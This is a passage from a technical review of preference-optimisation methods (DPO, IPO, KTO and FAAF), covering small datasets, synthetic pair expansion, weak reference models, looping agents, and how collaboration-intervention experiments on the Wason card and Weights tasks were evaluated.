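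The held-out pairs should also come from separate dialogues. If a pair from turn six of a dialogue is in the training set and one from turn seven is held out, the model has already seen most of the second pair's context. *LLMAdBench* (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on people's preferences about advertising in chatbot replies, and divided the data by question before creating extra copies of the pairs. Held-out accuracy had mostly levelled off by the second or third of five passes over 23,530 pairs. A fifth of 50 dialogues is only ten, so developers with that few should repeat the comparison with several splits.

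A low training loss can be misleading. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) scored many replies to each prompt with a reward model and compared ways of pairing them. Pairing the highest-scoring reply with the lowest gave the lowest DPO training loss, but models trained on pairs with a smaller gap performed better, which the paper tentatively attributes to overfitting. Nath and colleagues also paired the best-scoring intervention with the worst, so a low training loss in their experiments would not by itself have shown that the model had learned to help groups.

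### Comparing methods at different dataset sizes

Afzali, Khodabandeh and colleagues (2024) compared DPO, IPO and KTO in *Aligning Visual Contrastive Learning Models via Preference Optimization*, varying the amount of data and the regularisation coefficient. They trained CLIP, a contrastive model that matches images with captions, to ignore misleading words written on pictures, such as "cat" on a photograph of a dog. The preferred caption described the object and the rejected one described the written word.

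With few preference pairs, KTO had the highest accuracy, followed by IPO and then DPO, both on the training domain and on an unfamiliar dataset. With enough pairs, the three methods performed similarly. On real photographs with misleading labels, the fully trained models averaged 65.4 per cent for DPO, 67.5 for IPO and 66.3 for KTO, compared with 46.8 for the original CLIP. The researchers attribute DPO's poor results with few pairs to overfitting, and KTO's good results to its use of each pair as two separate examples.

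The settings make the explanation for DPO less certain. The main experiments on misleading words used β = 1 for DPO and 0.01 for IPO. At β = 1, DPO's gradient falls to about 1 per cent of its initial size by a margin of 5, whereas IPO's target margin at β = 0.01 is 50. Because the preference data covered so few cases, the experiments also added a KL penalty on ordinary images, with a coefficient of 1 for DPO and 0.01 for IPO. Relative to the initial gradient of the preference loss, this penalty was about 20,000 times weaker for IPO. If the experiments that varied the amount of data used the same settings, IPO did better with weaker regularisation, and DPO may have changed the model too little. The results of those experiments include only accuracies, so they cannot settle this.

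The sweep over β shows more clearly how IPO can limit what a model learns. Between 0.01 and 1.5, IPO was the most sensitive of the three methods to β, and large values reduced its accuracy. Its target margin falls from 50 to 0.33 over this range, and a margin of 0.33 raises the odds of the right caption over the misleading one by a factor of only 1.4. The researchers suggest that a large β makes the model spread probability evenly over all captions, but IPO's formula implies that the model stays close to the original CLIP, which is easily misled by written words. They also say IPO needs stronger constraints to work well, yet the β they chose for it imposed the weakest constraint in the sweep.

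CLIP chooses from a fixed list of captions, so the results may not carry over to dialogue. *Learning to Clarify* (2024) trained a seven-billion-parameter language model on conversations in which the model sometimes had to ask a clarifying question before answering. It tested the model on questions about financial tables (PACIFIC) and on requests for database queries (AmbigSQL). The table gives scores for the outcome of the conversation.

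| Training conversations | PACIFIC, SFT | PACIFIC, DPO | AmbigSQL, SFT | AmbigSQL, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61.3 | 45.2 | 21.9 | 35.9 |
| 100 | 60.3 | 31.5 | 43.3 | 45.3 |
| 250 | 63.3 | 62.5 | 51.0 | 47.0 |

DPO did much worse than SFT on PACIFIC with little data, but better on AmbigSQL. The two methods also trained on different replies. SFT used those in the original dataset, while DPO trained the model to prefer a larger Gemini model's replies to a smaller one's. When the pairs instead contrasted asking a question with answering directly, ordinary DPO scored 59.1 on PACIFIC with only 50 conversations. This was higher than its score with twice as many conversations and pairs that contrasted the two Gemini models' replies.

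Clear labels can also matter more than the number of pairs. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) trained a small model on 30 per cent of the human labels and had it label the other pairs. Larger models trained with DPO on the 30 per cent of those new labels with the highest confidence did better than models trained on human labels. They measured this by how often a separate reward model scored the trained model's reply higher than the SFT model's. Selecting too few pairs made the results worse. The full dataset had about 170,000 pairs, so even the selected subset had tens of thousands, far more than most collaboration projects could collect.

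Another method kept every pair and multiplied its loss by the small model's confidence. For the largest Qwen model, this raised the average score over training on human labels from 73.7 to 75.6 per cent with DPO and from 74.6 to 77.2 per cent with IPO. The weight scales a pair's gradient but doesn't change the margin at which its loss is lowest, so an uncertain pair still has an infinite target margin under DPO. Each result comes from a single run, and the differences between DPO and IPO are small.

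The ranking of methods can change with the amount of data. *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (2026) found that, with 1,000 examples, paired fine-tuning, which trains a model on conflicting preferences together, did better than training on one preference. This advantage disappeared at around 650 examples. A comparison of DPO and IPO at one dataset size therefore may not predict which will do better at another.

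### Adding synthetic pairs

Developers can enlarge a small dataset by copying its pairs and changing details. In the card task, they could replace U, S, 8 and 9 with E, T, 4 and 7 and keep the rest of the dialogue and the label. These copies teach the model that its advice should not depend on particular letters. With twenty versions of each pair, a dataset of 500 pairs also provides about 313 updates per pass instead of 16.

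But nobody has judged the new pairs. If GPT-4o chose the worse intervention in the original, all 20 versions have the same wrong label. A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent judgements m versions are worth, where ρ is the correlation between their labelling errors:

effective number = m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The table applies this to 500 pairs with 20 versions each.

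| Correlation ρ | Pairs in the dataset | Equivalent independent judgements |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 3,448 |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 952 |
| 0.9 | 10,000 | 552 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 500 |

Changing only the cards and copying the label makes the correlation 1, or very close to it. Even at a correlation of 0.5, all the versions of an original pair together give no more information than two independent judgements, however many versions there are. The copies also make a preference look more certain, because 20 labels now agree.

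Experiments with several ways of expanding preference data found little benefit. *Tulu 3* formed every possible pair from a dataset with four replies to each of 64,000 prompts, which gave 383,000 pairs. Average performance stayed about the same, and scores on three tests fell slightly. All six pairs for a prompt came from ratings of the same four replies, and any three margins that link all four replies determine the other three. However, adding new prompts improved performance on several tests, and prompts that the model had not seen in SFT worked slightly better than reused ones.

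In the CLIP experiments, Afzali and colleagues varied the number of misleading words they placed on each image. Using ten versions of each image instead of one raised accuracy on the training domain from 74.9 to 76.3 per cent, but accuracy on the unfamiliar dataset fell from 58.3 to 57.9 per cent.

Feng and Yang tried a much smaller expansion. They trained GPT-2 to continue Shakespeare's sonnets, using the original lines as the preferred continuations and the model's own as the rejected ones. With 65 pairs from 65 sonnets, DPO improved a measure of overlap with the original text by 0.28 points, about the same as the standard deviation between random seeds. With 325 pairs from the same 65 sonnets, it never improved on the SFT model. They attribute this to repeated training on a narrow set of prompts. The extra rejected continuations probably also resembled the originals more closely, because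 the 65-pair dataset used the least similar one for each sonnet. The DPO loss they give omits the reference model, so their results do not show how expansion affects how far the trained model moves from it.

For the card task, a dialogue in which Ben rejects the question about the 9 and gives a new reason may add a state missing from the original pairs. It would also require someone to judge which intervention helps next. Changing only the letters would add neither a new state nor a new judgement.

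## How a weak reference can lead to stalled and looping dialogue

A weak reference model can stall a dialogue only if it favours unhelpful replies in the situations that groups reach and training leaves that preference in place. The trained model must also keep giving such replies turn after turn, while its partners do nothing to break the pattern. If text already in the context makes repetition more likely, the stall can turn into a loop. Researchers have tested several of these steps, mostly on ordinary text generation and on single agents that use tools.

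### When training leaves a wrong ranking in place

IPO aims to raise the log-odds of the better reply over the worse one by 1/(2τ), whatever they were in the reference. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* works out what this means for a pair that the reference ranks wrongly. Let c be the reference's log-odds for the worse reply:

c = log( π_ref(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) )

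A model that exactly meets IPO's target has log-odds of 1/(2τ) − c for the better reply. The better reply therefore becomes the more probable one only if

1/(2τ) > c

Suppose a group has settled on cards U and 8, and the reference model then gives a stalling reply with probability 0.9 and one that advances the task with probability 0.1. If these are the only two replies, c is log 9, or about 2.2, and training reverses the ranking only if τ is below 0.228. A model that meets the target gives the advancing reply 15 per cent of the time at τ = 1, 45 per cent at τ = 0.25 and 94 per cent at τ = 0.1.

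The threshold matters most under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. If we treat each reply as a single choice, a model trained at τ = 0.25 would stall every time, and one trained at τ = 0.2 would advance the task every time. With sampling, the first model would advance it 45 per cent of the time and the second 58 per cent.

For whole replies, c can be much larger than 2.2 because it adds up over tokens. If two replies have 50 tokens each and their log-probabilities differ by an average of 0.4 per token, c is 20, and τ would have to be below 0.025 to reverse that ranking. At τ = 0.1, a model that met the target would still make the better reply about three million times less likely than the worse one. If the software averages log-probabilities over tokens, the same gap is only 0.4, so the target would be more than large enough to reverse the ranking, although few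 runs would reach it.

DPO has no such limit when the better reply always wins. The same paper proves that a DPO-trained model ranks a pair correctly exactly when its loss on that pair is at most −log σ(βc). At β = 0.1, the loss must fall from 0.69 to 0.59 if c is 2.2, but to 0.13 if c is 20.

Real runs seldom get that far. The researchers used DPO to train three models on HH-RLHF and tracked individual pairs. For Pythia 2.8B, when the loss on held-out pairs was lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10 per cent of the reference's wrong rankings. Most of the growth in margins was on pairs that the reference already ranked correctly. The pairs hardest to correct were also much longer than the easy ones.

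A DPO-trained model can therefore keep most of its reference's wrong rankings, even though the DPO loss doesn't limit the margin. Longer training would correct more of these rankings but might not improve the replies. As the weights moved further from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising, but GPT-4 began to prefer the model's replies less often.

### From one stalled turn to ten

If every turn were an independent draw, the chance of no progress in ten turns would be the chance of a stalling reply raised to the tenth power. For the reference in the example, this is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent. Even weak training would then help a great deal, because small improvements at each turn would accumulate over the dialogue.

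But each reply becomes part of the next context, so a stalled turn can make another one more likely. The last column of the table shows the effect if every stalled turn adds an illustrative 0.5 to the log-odds of stalling on the next turn.

| Model | Advancing reply at the first turn | No progress in ten turns, if turns are independent | No progress in ten turns, if stalls reinforce each other |
|---|---|---|---|
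| Reference | 10% | 35% | 76% |
| IPO, τ = 1 | 15% | 19% | 65% |
| IPO, τ = 0.25 | 45% | 0.2% | 18% |
| IPO, τ = 0.1 | 94% | almost nil | almost nil |

With reinforcement, the model trained at τ = 0.25 fails to make progress in almost a fifth of dialogues, although its first reply is nearly as likely to help as not. Most of that risk comes from the first few turns. After four stalls in a row, the model's chance of stalling again has risen from 55 to 90 per cent.

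The dependence can also make an advancing reply more likely, for example if Ben changes the context by saying something new about the 9. The calculation assumes that the margin is the same at every turn, but the training pairs may contain few contexts in which the model has already stalled several times.

### Does repetition make further repetition more likely?

In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured how repetition affects a language model's probabilities. They trained a model with 750 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, then gave it contexts that repeated one sentence up to 100 times. For example, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love".

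A single earlier copy of the sentence raised the probability of more than 90 per cent of its tokens. Each further copy almost always raised the probabilities again, until they levelled off. The researchers call this the self-reinforcement effect. The model probably didn't learn it by imitating its training text, where only about 0.02 per cent of sentences repeated the one before.

The effect was stronger for sentences that were already probable at their first appearance. If this holds in dialogue, a reference model's stock phrases would be most likely to turn into loops, because they start with the highest probabilities. This is the best support for a link between a weak reference and looping, although the experiment involved exact repetition in continuous prose, without a conversation partner.

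The effect also appears in larger models. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) tested several, including OPT models with up to 30 billion parameters, and found that ten copies of a sentence clearly raised its probability in all of them. Even one repeated token was enough to trigger the effect.

*Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) extends the idea to spoken dialogue, using two models that can listen and speak at the same time. The researchers inserted the word "purple" into conversations where it had not appeared. The more often they inserted it, the more often both models said it over the next 20 seconds. In one model, the word that dominated a loop had already become more frequent before the loop began.

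If a model's earlier replies make its later ones worse, removing the earlier ones from the context should help. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports that this partly restored performance on mathematics problems spread over several turns, which suggests that premature answers interfere with later ones. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) introduces a more precise test, which involves editing one earlier reply and then replaying the user's recorded messages. The same test on a group dialogue could show whether one bland intervention makes the next more likely, although real partners might have responded differently to the edited intervention.

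In agents that use tools, an earlier action in the context can have the opposite effect. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied agents that solve programming problems by calling tools. They define a loop as a call repeated with the same arguments that returns the same result. They took 300 points from 253 tasks at which an agent based on Qwen3-8B was about to act, and sampled its next action with and without the record of its latest completed call. The agent repeated that call in 3.3 per cent of samples with the record and 48.8 per cent without it.

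The record includes the result of the call, which gives the agent a reason not to repeat the call. In a follow-up experiment, the record had much less effect at points where an earlier repeat had returned something new and trying again was reasonable. The outcome shown in the context therefore seems to matter, not only whether the words have appeared before. A group dialogue may contain no clear outcome. For example, if Ana and Ben politely agree with a vague intervention, nothing in the context marks it as finished or failed.

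Loops became more common later in a task. When the agent could see its full history, 2.3 per cent of its first five actions were repeats, compared with 13.9 per cent of actions 16 to 20. Self-reinforcement may have contributed, but the agent also has more past actions to repeat as a task goes on, and only the harder or less successful runs reach 16 actions.

### Training an agent out of its loops

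Chen and colleagues also tested whether preference training removes loops. With the agent's history summarised whenever it exceeded 4,096 tokens, the original Qwen3-8B looped at least once in 57.3 per cent of tasks. This model also served as the reference, so the reference was weak at avoiding loops.

The researchers built the preference pairs without human or model judges. Whenever the agent repeated a call, they used that call as the worse action. The better action was the first later one in the same run that broke the loop. They trained on 8,000 of these pairs in one pass, using DPO with β = 0.05, and compared the result with other methods on the same pairs.

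| Training | Tasks with a loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% |
| SFT on the better actions | 37.7% | 21.3% |
| DPO with an "anchor" | 27.0% | 21.3% |
| IPO | 11.7% | 24.0% |
| DPO | 6.1% | 25.9% |

The "anchor" is the likelihood term that developers sometimes add to DPO. Despite its name, this term does not use the reference model, so the increase in loops from 6.1 to 27.0 per cent is evidence about adding imitation to DPO, not about KL regularisation.

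The training logs support this reading. DPO alone lowered the average log-probability of the better action from −44.0 to −51.1, and that of the looping action much further, from −40.6 to −132.6. With the anchor, both log-probabilities rose, the better action's from −43.6 to −3.1 and the looping action's from −40.4 to −28.7. The anchored model moved far from its reference on these actions, yet it still looped more often than the model trained with DPO alone.

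DPO made both actions in a pair less likely, the displacement that Razin and colleagues described. Much of the probability moved to submitting a final answer. In contexts where the original model had looped, the share of next actions that did this rose from 3.6 to 24.0 per cent, while the share that matched the better action in the pair stayed at about 20 per cent. This helps to explain why the Qwen3-8B agent almost stopped looping but solved hardly any more tasks. In the card task, the equivalent would be for a model to stop praising U and 8 and suggest submitting them instead.

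In larger models, fewer loops did come with more solved tasks. The share of tasks solved rose from 45.1 to 52.3 per cent with Qwen3-14B, and from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent with Qwen3-32B. Loop counts and progress do not always improve together, so an experiment on collaboration needs to measure both.

The experiment that does bear on KL regularisation varied β in DPO, with the data and other settings unchanged.

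| β | Tasks with a loop | Tasks solved | Average actions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 17.3% | 16.3% | 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 6.1% | 25.9% | 4.7 |
| 0.1 | 17.7% | 23.0% | 6.9 |
| 0.2 | 36.7% | 25.0% | 10.6 |
| No training | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.0 |

Between β = 0.05 and β = 0.2, the agent kept more of the reference's loops as regularisation got stronger. This is the most direct evidence that staying near a looping reference can preserve its loops. At β = 0.01, however, the agent usually gave up after about two actions, solved far fewer tasks and still looped more often than at β = 0.05. The researchers did not report the KL divergence, and each value except β = 0.05 had only one run.

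The agent also kept its loops when settings other than β limited how much training changed it. At β = 0.05, reducing the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value raised the loop rate from 6.1 to 35.3 per cent, and reducing the adapter's rank from 32 to 8 raised it to 25.3 per cent.

The number of updates mattered more than the number of pairs. After one pass over 1,000 pairs, the agent still looped in 45.1 per cent of tasks. On a separate set of 128 tasks, where the original model looped in 66.1 per cent, eight passes over 1,003 pairs reduced the loop rate to 9.4 per cent. One pass over all 8,000 pairs, which took about the same number of updates, reduced it to 5.5 per cent. Updates on pairs of randomly chosen actions did not help. After about 500 such updates the loop rate was 69.5 per cent, so moving away from the reference reduced loops only when the pairs showed what to avoid.

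IPO left loops in nearly twice as many tasks as DPO did, which fits the idea that IPO holds a model closer to its reference. But Chen and colleagues tuned β for DPO on separate tasks and ran IPO once with its default settings. At β = 0.1, a common default, DPO left loops in 17.7 per cent of tasks, more than IPO did. In this experiment, changing β within DPO therefore made a larger difference than switching from DPO to IPO.

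### A case where weakening β did not help

Choudhury and Sodhi (2024), in *Better than Your Teacher*, provide evidence against a simple link between β and stalling. They trained Llama 3 8B to play ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent has 30 actions to complete a household task such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. Their starting model, trained by SFT on demonstrations, typically failed by searching shelves or drawers one by one until it ran out of actions. In a shopping task, the corresponding model kept browsing pages of products after it had found a suitable one. Both failures amount to stalling, and the starting model was also DPO's reference.

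GPT-4o then corrected the agent's actions in the games the agent had lost. GPT-4o had information that the agent lacked, such as the location of each object, but was instructed to give reasons that did not reveal it. Each correction formed a preference pair with the agent's own action. The table shows the share of games won after one round of training, both in the kinds of game used for training and in unfamiliar ones.

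| Training | Familiar games won | Unfamiliar games won |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 68.6% | 65.7% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 74.3% | 71.6% |
| DPO, β = 0.01 | 74.3% | 70.9% |
| KTO, better actions only | 87.1% | 88.1% |
| SFT on the corrections | 96.4% | 91.0% |

Reducing β to a tenth made no difference on familiar games, and the model succeeded at one fewer of the 134 unfamiliar ones. If β had been holding the model near its reference, the weaker setting should have helped. Choudhury and Sodhi suggest that SFT did better because it uses the corrections more aggressively, treating each as better than every alternative and not just better than the agent's own action. To test this, they ran KTO with no weight on the worse actions, which makes it resemble SFT, and its results on the unfamiliar games came close to SFT's.

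A short DPO run could also explain the result, since β has little effect while the margins are still small. In that case the model would have stayed near its reference because it received too few updates, and changing β would have been the wrong remedy. The researchers report neither the margins nor the KL divergence, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

SFT was the best method in ALFWorld and the worst in the experiments on repeated tool calls, possibly because the better actions came from different sources. In ALFWorld, they came from a stronger model with access to the objects' locations, so imitating them taught the agent a new way to search. In the other experiments, they were the agent's own later actions, and 82.6 per cent of the pairs came from runs that failed. Imitating those actions taught the agent little, but contrasting them with the repeated call singled out a specific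 mistake. Training for group dialogue could use imitation if the reference model cannot help, or contrast if it can help but seldom does.

### Other causes of loops

Greedy decoding can produce loops without any preference training. Once a repeated sentence becomes the most probable continuation, greedy decoding always selects it, and each copy makes the next more probable. Xu and colleagues suggest that sampling helps because the sentences it produces tend to be less probable to begin with, and because it can pick a different token even when repetition is the most likely choice. *Penalty Decoding* (2023) likewise found marked self-reinforcement with greedy decoding and much less with sampling.

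Changing the decoding method did not reduce the loops in tool use. Chen and colleagues normally used greedy decoding, which gave the untrained agent a loop rate of 57.3 per cent. The rate rose to 63.3 per cent when they sampled at a temperature of 0.7, and to 65.7 per cent with a penalty on repeated tokens. A model can express the same unhelpful idea in different words, or reach the same tool call by different reasoning, so sampling should be more effective against repeated sentences than against the stalls in which Ana and Ben hear three versions of the same encouragement.

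Training can also cause repetition by making a model overconfident in its answers. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, used reinforcement learning to train a model on mathematics problems, allowing one attempt at each. They then let it retry after each wrong answer. In nearly 70 per cent of the problems it got wrong five times in a row, it gave the same answer every time.

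They explain this with the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent replies to the same context are identical:

collision probability = Σ π(y|x)²

The sum, taken over all replies, is close to one when a single reply has nearly all the probability. It is never lower than e^(−H), where H is the entropy, a measure of how widely the distribution spreads. Reinforcement learning tends to reduce entropy, which raises this minimum chance of repetition for a model that ignores feedback.

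In the example with two kinds of reply, the collision probability (the chance of giving the same kind of reply twice) is 0.82 for the reference and 0.89 for the model trained at τ = 0.1, even though the trained model stalls far less often. If the group ignores the trained model's question about the 9, it may well ask again.

Off-the-shelf models show the same tendency. Liu and colleagues compared several before and after single-turn reinforcement learning, and the share of distinct answers across turns fell in every case. It fell from 78.0 to 65.7 per cent in a 32-billion-parameter model, and from 38.0 to 15.4 per cent in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with a different algorithm. Training that included the earlier attempts and the request to try again raised multi-turn success by up to 14 per cent.

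If a model loops because training has concentrated probability on one reply, a stronger KL penalty could keep more of the reference's variety. Loops caused by a weak reference call for a weaker penalty instead. DPO can also concentrate probability on one reply, so a developer who sees a DPO-trained model looping should check whether the repeated reply was already common in the reference before reducing β.

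Lost context is another cause of looping. The untrained Qwen3-8B agent looped in 29.0 per cent of tasks with its full history, 57.3 per cent when history beyond 4,096 tokens was summarised, and 64.7 per cent when the limit was 2,048 tokens. Most of the increase came from calls recorded only in a summary. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a larger model, also looped more with summaries. On tasks long enough to need a summary, it looped 33.1 per cent of the time with its full history and 61.9 per cent with summaries.

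The agent still looped in 52.0 to 62.7 per cent of tasks when it was given summaries that listed its past actions or warned against repeating them. Chen and colleagues also tried software that refused to run a repeated call and returned the earlier result with a warning. The agent still proposed such calls in 71.3 per cent of tasks, about as often as before. Missing information caused some of the loops, but the agent also failed to use information it had.

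A dialogue of ten or fifteen short turns may fit easily into a model's context. But if the software cuts off early turns, the model may no longer have the ones in which the group considered the 9 card, and it may raise that card again as if it were new. Running the same model with the full dialogue would test this without retraining.

Finally, the partner may be the one repeating. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025) connected two pretrained models, Mistral Nemo and Llama 2 13B, so that each continued the other's latest text. They ran 50 conversations of 25 turns, each starting from a different sentence, at a sampling temperature of 0.7. In 35 of them, the models started repeating, and from then on they usually copied each other until the end. One conversation began with train stations at night and ended with a list of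 local shops and services that the speaker liked to visit.

Neither model had received preference training, so these loops did not depend on DPO, IPO or a reference model. The set-up made repetition unusually likely, because the models had no task or instructions and could see only the latest message. Even so, a trained model in a group can start repeating itself because its partners do, particularly if they are language models too. In simulated groups like those of Nath and colleagues, a member who keeps restating the case for U and 8 adds a copy to the context each time. To find out where such a loop starts, experimenters could keep the trained model and replace only its partners.

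## What collaboration experiments found for DPO and IPO

The published comparisons of DPO and IPO in group dialogue come from one laboratory at Colorado State University. Its researchers compared single interventions by models trained with each method, tested trained intervention agents in whole dialogues, and trained the group members who receive interventions. IPO did worse than DPO in several comparisons, about as well in others, and better in a second version of the whole-dialogue experiment.

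### The tasks and the training pairs

DeliData is a collection of 500 text chats in which small groups attempted the Wason card task. Each person chose cards alone before the group discussed the choice. The Weights Task data comes from recordings of ten groups of three people, almost three hours in total. The groups knew that the red block weighed 10 grams and used a balance scale to work out the weights of the blue (10 grams), green (20 grams), purple (30 grams) and yellow (50 grams) blocks.

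People seldom prompted each other to reconsider: the card groups asked an average of 3.5 probing questions each, and the Weights Task groups made about four comparable interventions. This was too little data to train on, so the researchers relied on the pairs that GPT-4o generated and scored. For the card task, GPT-4o continued 400 human chats for 15 turns each, producing one pair per turn, or 6,000 in total. The researchers expanded these to 68,618 by replacing cards with others of the same kind. For the Weights Task, GPT-4o simulated groups with varied personalities and produced 56,689 pairs without such replacements.

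Each pair comes with a description of the frictive state, the conflict of beliefs that may be holding the group back. In the card task, preferred interventions scored an average of 8.0 out of 10 and rejected ones 4.0. In the Weights Task, the averages were 8.5 and 6.0.

An example that Nath and colleagues present as a success shows how these scores can go wrong. The cards were 3, U, 8 and V, so the right choice was U and 3, but the group had settled on U, 8 and 3. The intervention was a question about whether odd numbers mattered as well as vowels. The simulated members agreed that they should check the 3 along with U and 8, and GPT-4o gave the intervention 10 out of 10. Nath and colleagues describe the group as moving from U and 8 to a set that included the 3, but the group's answer already included the 3. This was a stall, because the members restated a wrong answer. If many labels reward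 such exchanges, both DPO and IPO would teach a model to stall, and weaker regularisation would make this worse.

### Single interventions

Nath, Graff and colleagues (2025), in *Frictional Agent Alignment Framework*, compared DPO and IPO with a method of their own, FAAF. It uses a squared loss like IPO's but adds two margins together:

loss = (1 − β(h₁ + h₂))²

Here h₁ is the margin between the two interventions when the model's input includes the dialogue and the description of the frictive state, and h₂ is the margin when the input includes only the dialogue. The loss is lowest when h₁ + h₂ = 1/β.

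The reason for the second margin is a cancellation. If x is the dialogue, φ the description and f an intervention, then

log π(f|x, φ) = log π(f, φ|x) − log π(φ|x)

The last term is the same for both interventions in a pair, so it disappears from h₁. The researchers argue that h₁ alone therefore teaches the model how to respond to a given conflict but not which conflicts matter, and that h₂ restores this signal. They treat the probability of an intervention without a description as an average over all possible descriptions, which need not hold for a language model that simply receives a shorter prompt.

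All the models were based on Llama 3 8B Instruct, and DPO and IPO training started from its SFT version. At sampled points in held-out dialogues, GPT-4o compared each trained model's intervention with one from the SFT model, in both orders. The table shows how often it preferred the trained model's intervention.

| Dialogues | DPO | IPO | FAAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card task | 70.8 ± 1.4% | 70.1 ± 1.4% | 75.7 ± 1.4% |
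| Weights Task, simulated groups | 82.9 ± 1.3% | 83.0 ± 1.3% | 91.5 ± 0.9% |
| Weights Task, human groups | 89.0 ± 3.1% | 82.0 ± 3.8% | 90.9 ± 2.9% |

DPO and IPO perform almost equally well on the first two sets. On the simulated Weights Task, GPT-4o also rated IPO's interventions above DPO's on six of seven qualities, including how specific and thought-provoking they were. If IPO had barely changed the model, GPT-4o would have been comparing very similar texts, and the win rate should have been close to 50 per cent.

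DPO has a seven-point lead on transcripts of human groups, which contain hesitations and unfinished sentences unlike anything in the training pairs. The lead is about 1.4 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The size of the standard errors implies only about 100 comparisons, or 50 contexts judged in both orders.

The researchers also varied β in FAAF. Nath (2026), in *The Generative Friction Trilogy*, a doctoral dissertation that covers all three studies, lists the values as 10, 5, 1 and 0.01. At β = 10, training was stable and the model best separated preferred from rejected interventions. At 5 and below, the model improved at first but soon gave the preferred interventions a low probability.

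The strictest target, set by β = 10, worked best. It requires h₁ and h₂ to add up to only 0.1, compared with 100 at β = 0.01. We would expect the opposite if regularisation were the main obstacle. But the evidence consists of training curves, and no group used these models. A larger β also inflates the usual measure of reward, which multiplies the margin by β. In later dialogue experiments, the lab tested a similar range of β, with a target of 1/(2β), and chose β = 0.1.

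Another result suggests that training settings mattered a great deal. FAAF without h₂ has the same form of loss as IPO, a squared loss with a finite target, but on the simulated Weights Task a separate reward model scored its interventions higher than IPO's in 72.2 per cent of comparisons.

### Whole dialogues with an intervention agent

In *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate*, Nath and colleagues put the trained agents into 50 ten-turn dialogues on each task. A separate copy of GPT-4o-mini played each group member, and the agent intervened on every turn. The card dialogues began with human chats from DeliData, and the Weights Task dialogues began with only the rules and the red block's weight.

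The researchers gave each final choice a strict score for exactly the right cards and a partial score, which awarded a quarter point each for choosing the vowel, choosing the odd number, leaving the even number and leaving the consonant. If the cards are U, S, 8 and 9, the common wrong answer of U and 8 scores 0.5 on the partial score, and a group that chooses only U scores 0.75. For the Weights Task, GPT-4o extracted the propositions that all members agreed on, and the researchers checked them against the true weights.

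Every comparison covered both cooperative partners, who could use an intervention if they found it relevant, and resistant partners, who were prompted to only pretend to accept it.

| Agent and partners | Exact card choice | Partial card score | Propositions agreed | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, cooperative | 0.355 ± 0.012 | 0.806 ± 0.004 | 4.27 ± 0.14 | 12.4 ± 0.9% |
| DPO, cooperative | 0.418 ± 0.010 | 0.831 ± 0.003 | 5.71 ± 0.14 | 16.6 ± 0.9% |
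| IPO, cooperative | 0.352 ± 0.009 | 0.825 ± 0.003 | 3.82 ± 0.09 | 14.0 ± 0.9% |
| FAAF, cooperative | 0.485 ± 0.010 | 0.851 ± 0.003 | 5.14 ± 0.15 | 7.1 ± 0.4% |
| SFT, resistant | 0.283 ± 0.012 | 0.702 ± 0.006 | 3.92 ± 0.10 | 9.9 ± 0.7% |
| DPO, resistant | 0.428 ± 0.012 | 0.794 ± 0.006 | 5.76 ± 0.14 | 8.4 ± 0.6% |
| IPO, resistant | 0.391 ± 0.012 | 0.774 ± 0.005 | 4.16 ± 0.13 | 6.2 ± 0.4% |
| FAAF, resistant | 0.526 ± 0.013 | 0.844 ± 0.005 | 8.30 ± 0.27 | 7.8 ± 0.5% |

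With cooperative partners, groups with the IPO model found the exact card choice about as often as groups with the SFT model and agreed on slightly fewer propositions. Of the results, this one most suggests that IPO kept its model near the reference. With resistant partners, the IPO groups agreed on fewer propositions than the DPO groups but made fewer errors, and they did better than the SFT groups on every measure in the table.

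The published standard errors are probably too small. For the Weights Task, the appendix gives a formula that divides the variation between dialogues by the square root of the number of turns, or alternatively the number of dialogues. The ten turns in a dialogue are not independent, so standard errors based on turns would be too small by a factor of about 3.2. Even after that correction, DPO leads IPO by about 3.6 standard errors with cooperative partners, while IPO and the SFT model differ by less than one.

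DPO's lead of 0.066 on the exact card choice is much less certain. With 50 results, each a success or a failure, and a success rate near 0.4, the standard error would be about 0.07, several times the published figure. DPO's lead could therefore be due to chance, and so could IPO's lead of 0.108 over the SFT model with resistant partners.

Some dialogues with cooperative groups also seem to be missing. Each dialogue ends with a whole number of agreed propositions, so an average over 50 dialogues must be a multiple of 0.02. The averages for resistant groups are, but those for cooperative groups are not. IPO's average, 3.822 to three decimal places, fits 45 dialogues, and so does the SFT model's. DPO's average of 5.714 fits 42 or 49. If the missing dialogues failed for reasons related to the agent, leaving them out could have changed the comparison.

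A further problem with the Weights Task is that the prompts give simulated members no scale readings, so they can agree on the yellow block's weight only by guessing, inventing a measurement or following a hint. The true weights are the same in every dialogue. According to Nath and colleagues, GPT-4o received those weights when it generated the simulated conversations for training, so an agent may have learned the answers. Some of the differences in common ground could therefore reflect how much each agent revealed about the weights, rather than how well it helped the group reason.

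In the card task, 28.8 per cent of members in IPO's cooperative groups changed their stance on at least one card between one turn and the next, compared with 26.4 per cent in DPO's and 26.0 per cent in the SFT model's. This measure bears more directly on stalls, because we would expect fewer changes if IPO's agent had brought discussion to a halt. However, a member who switches back and forth also counts as changing, so we cannot rule out a stall from this measure.

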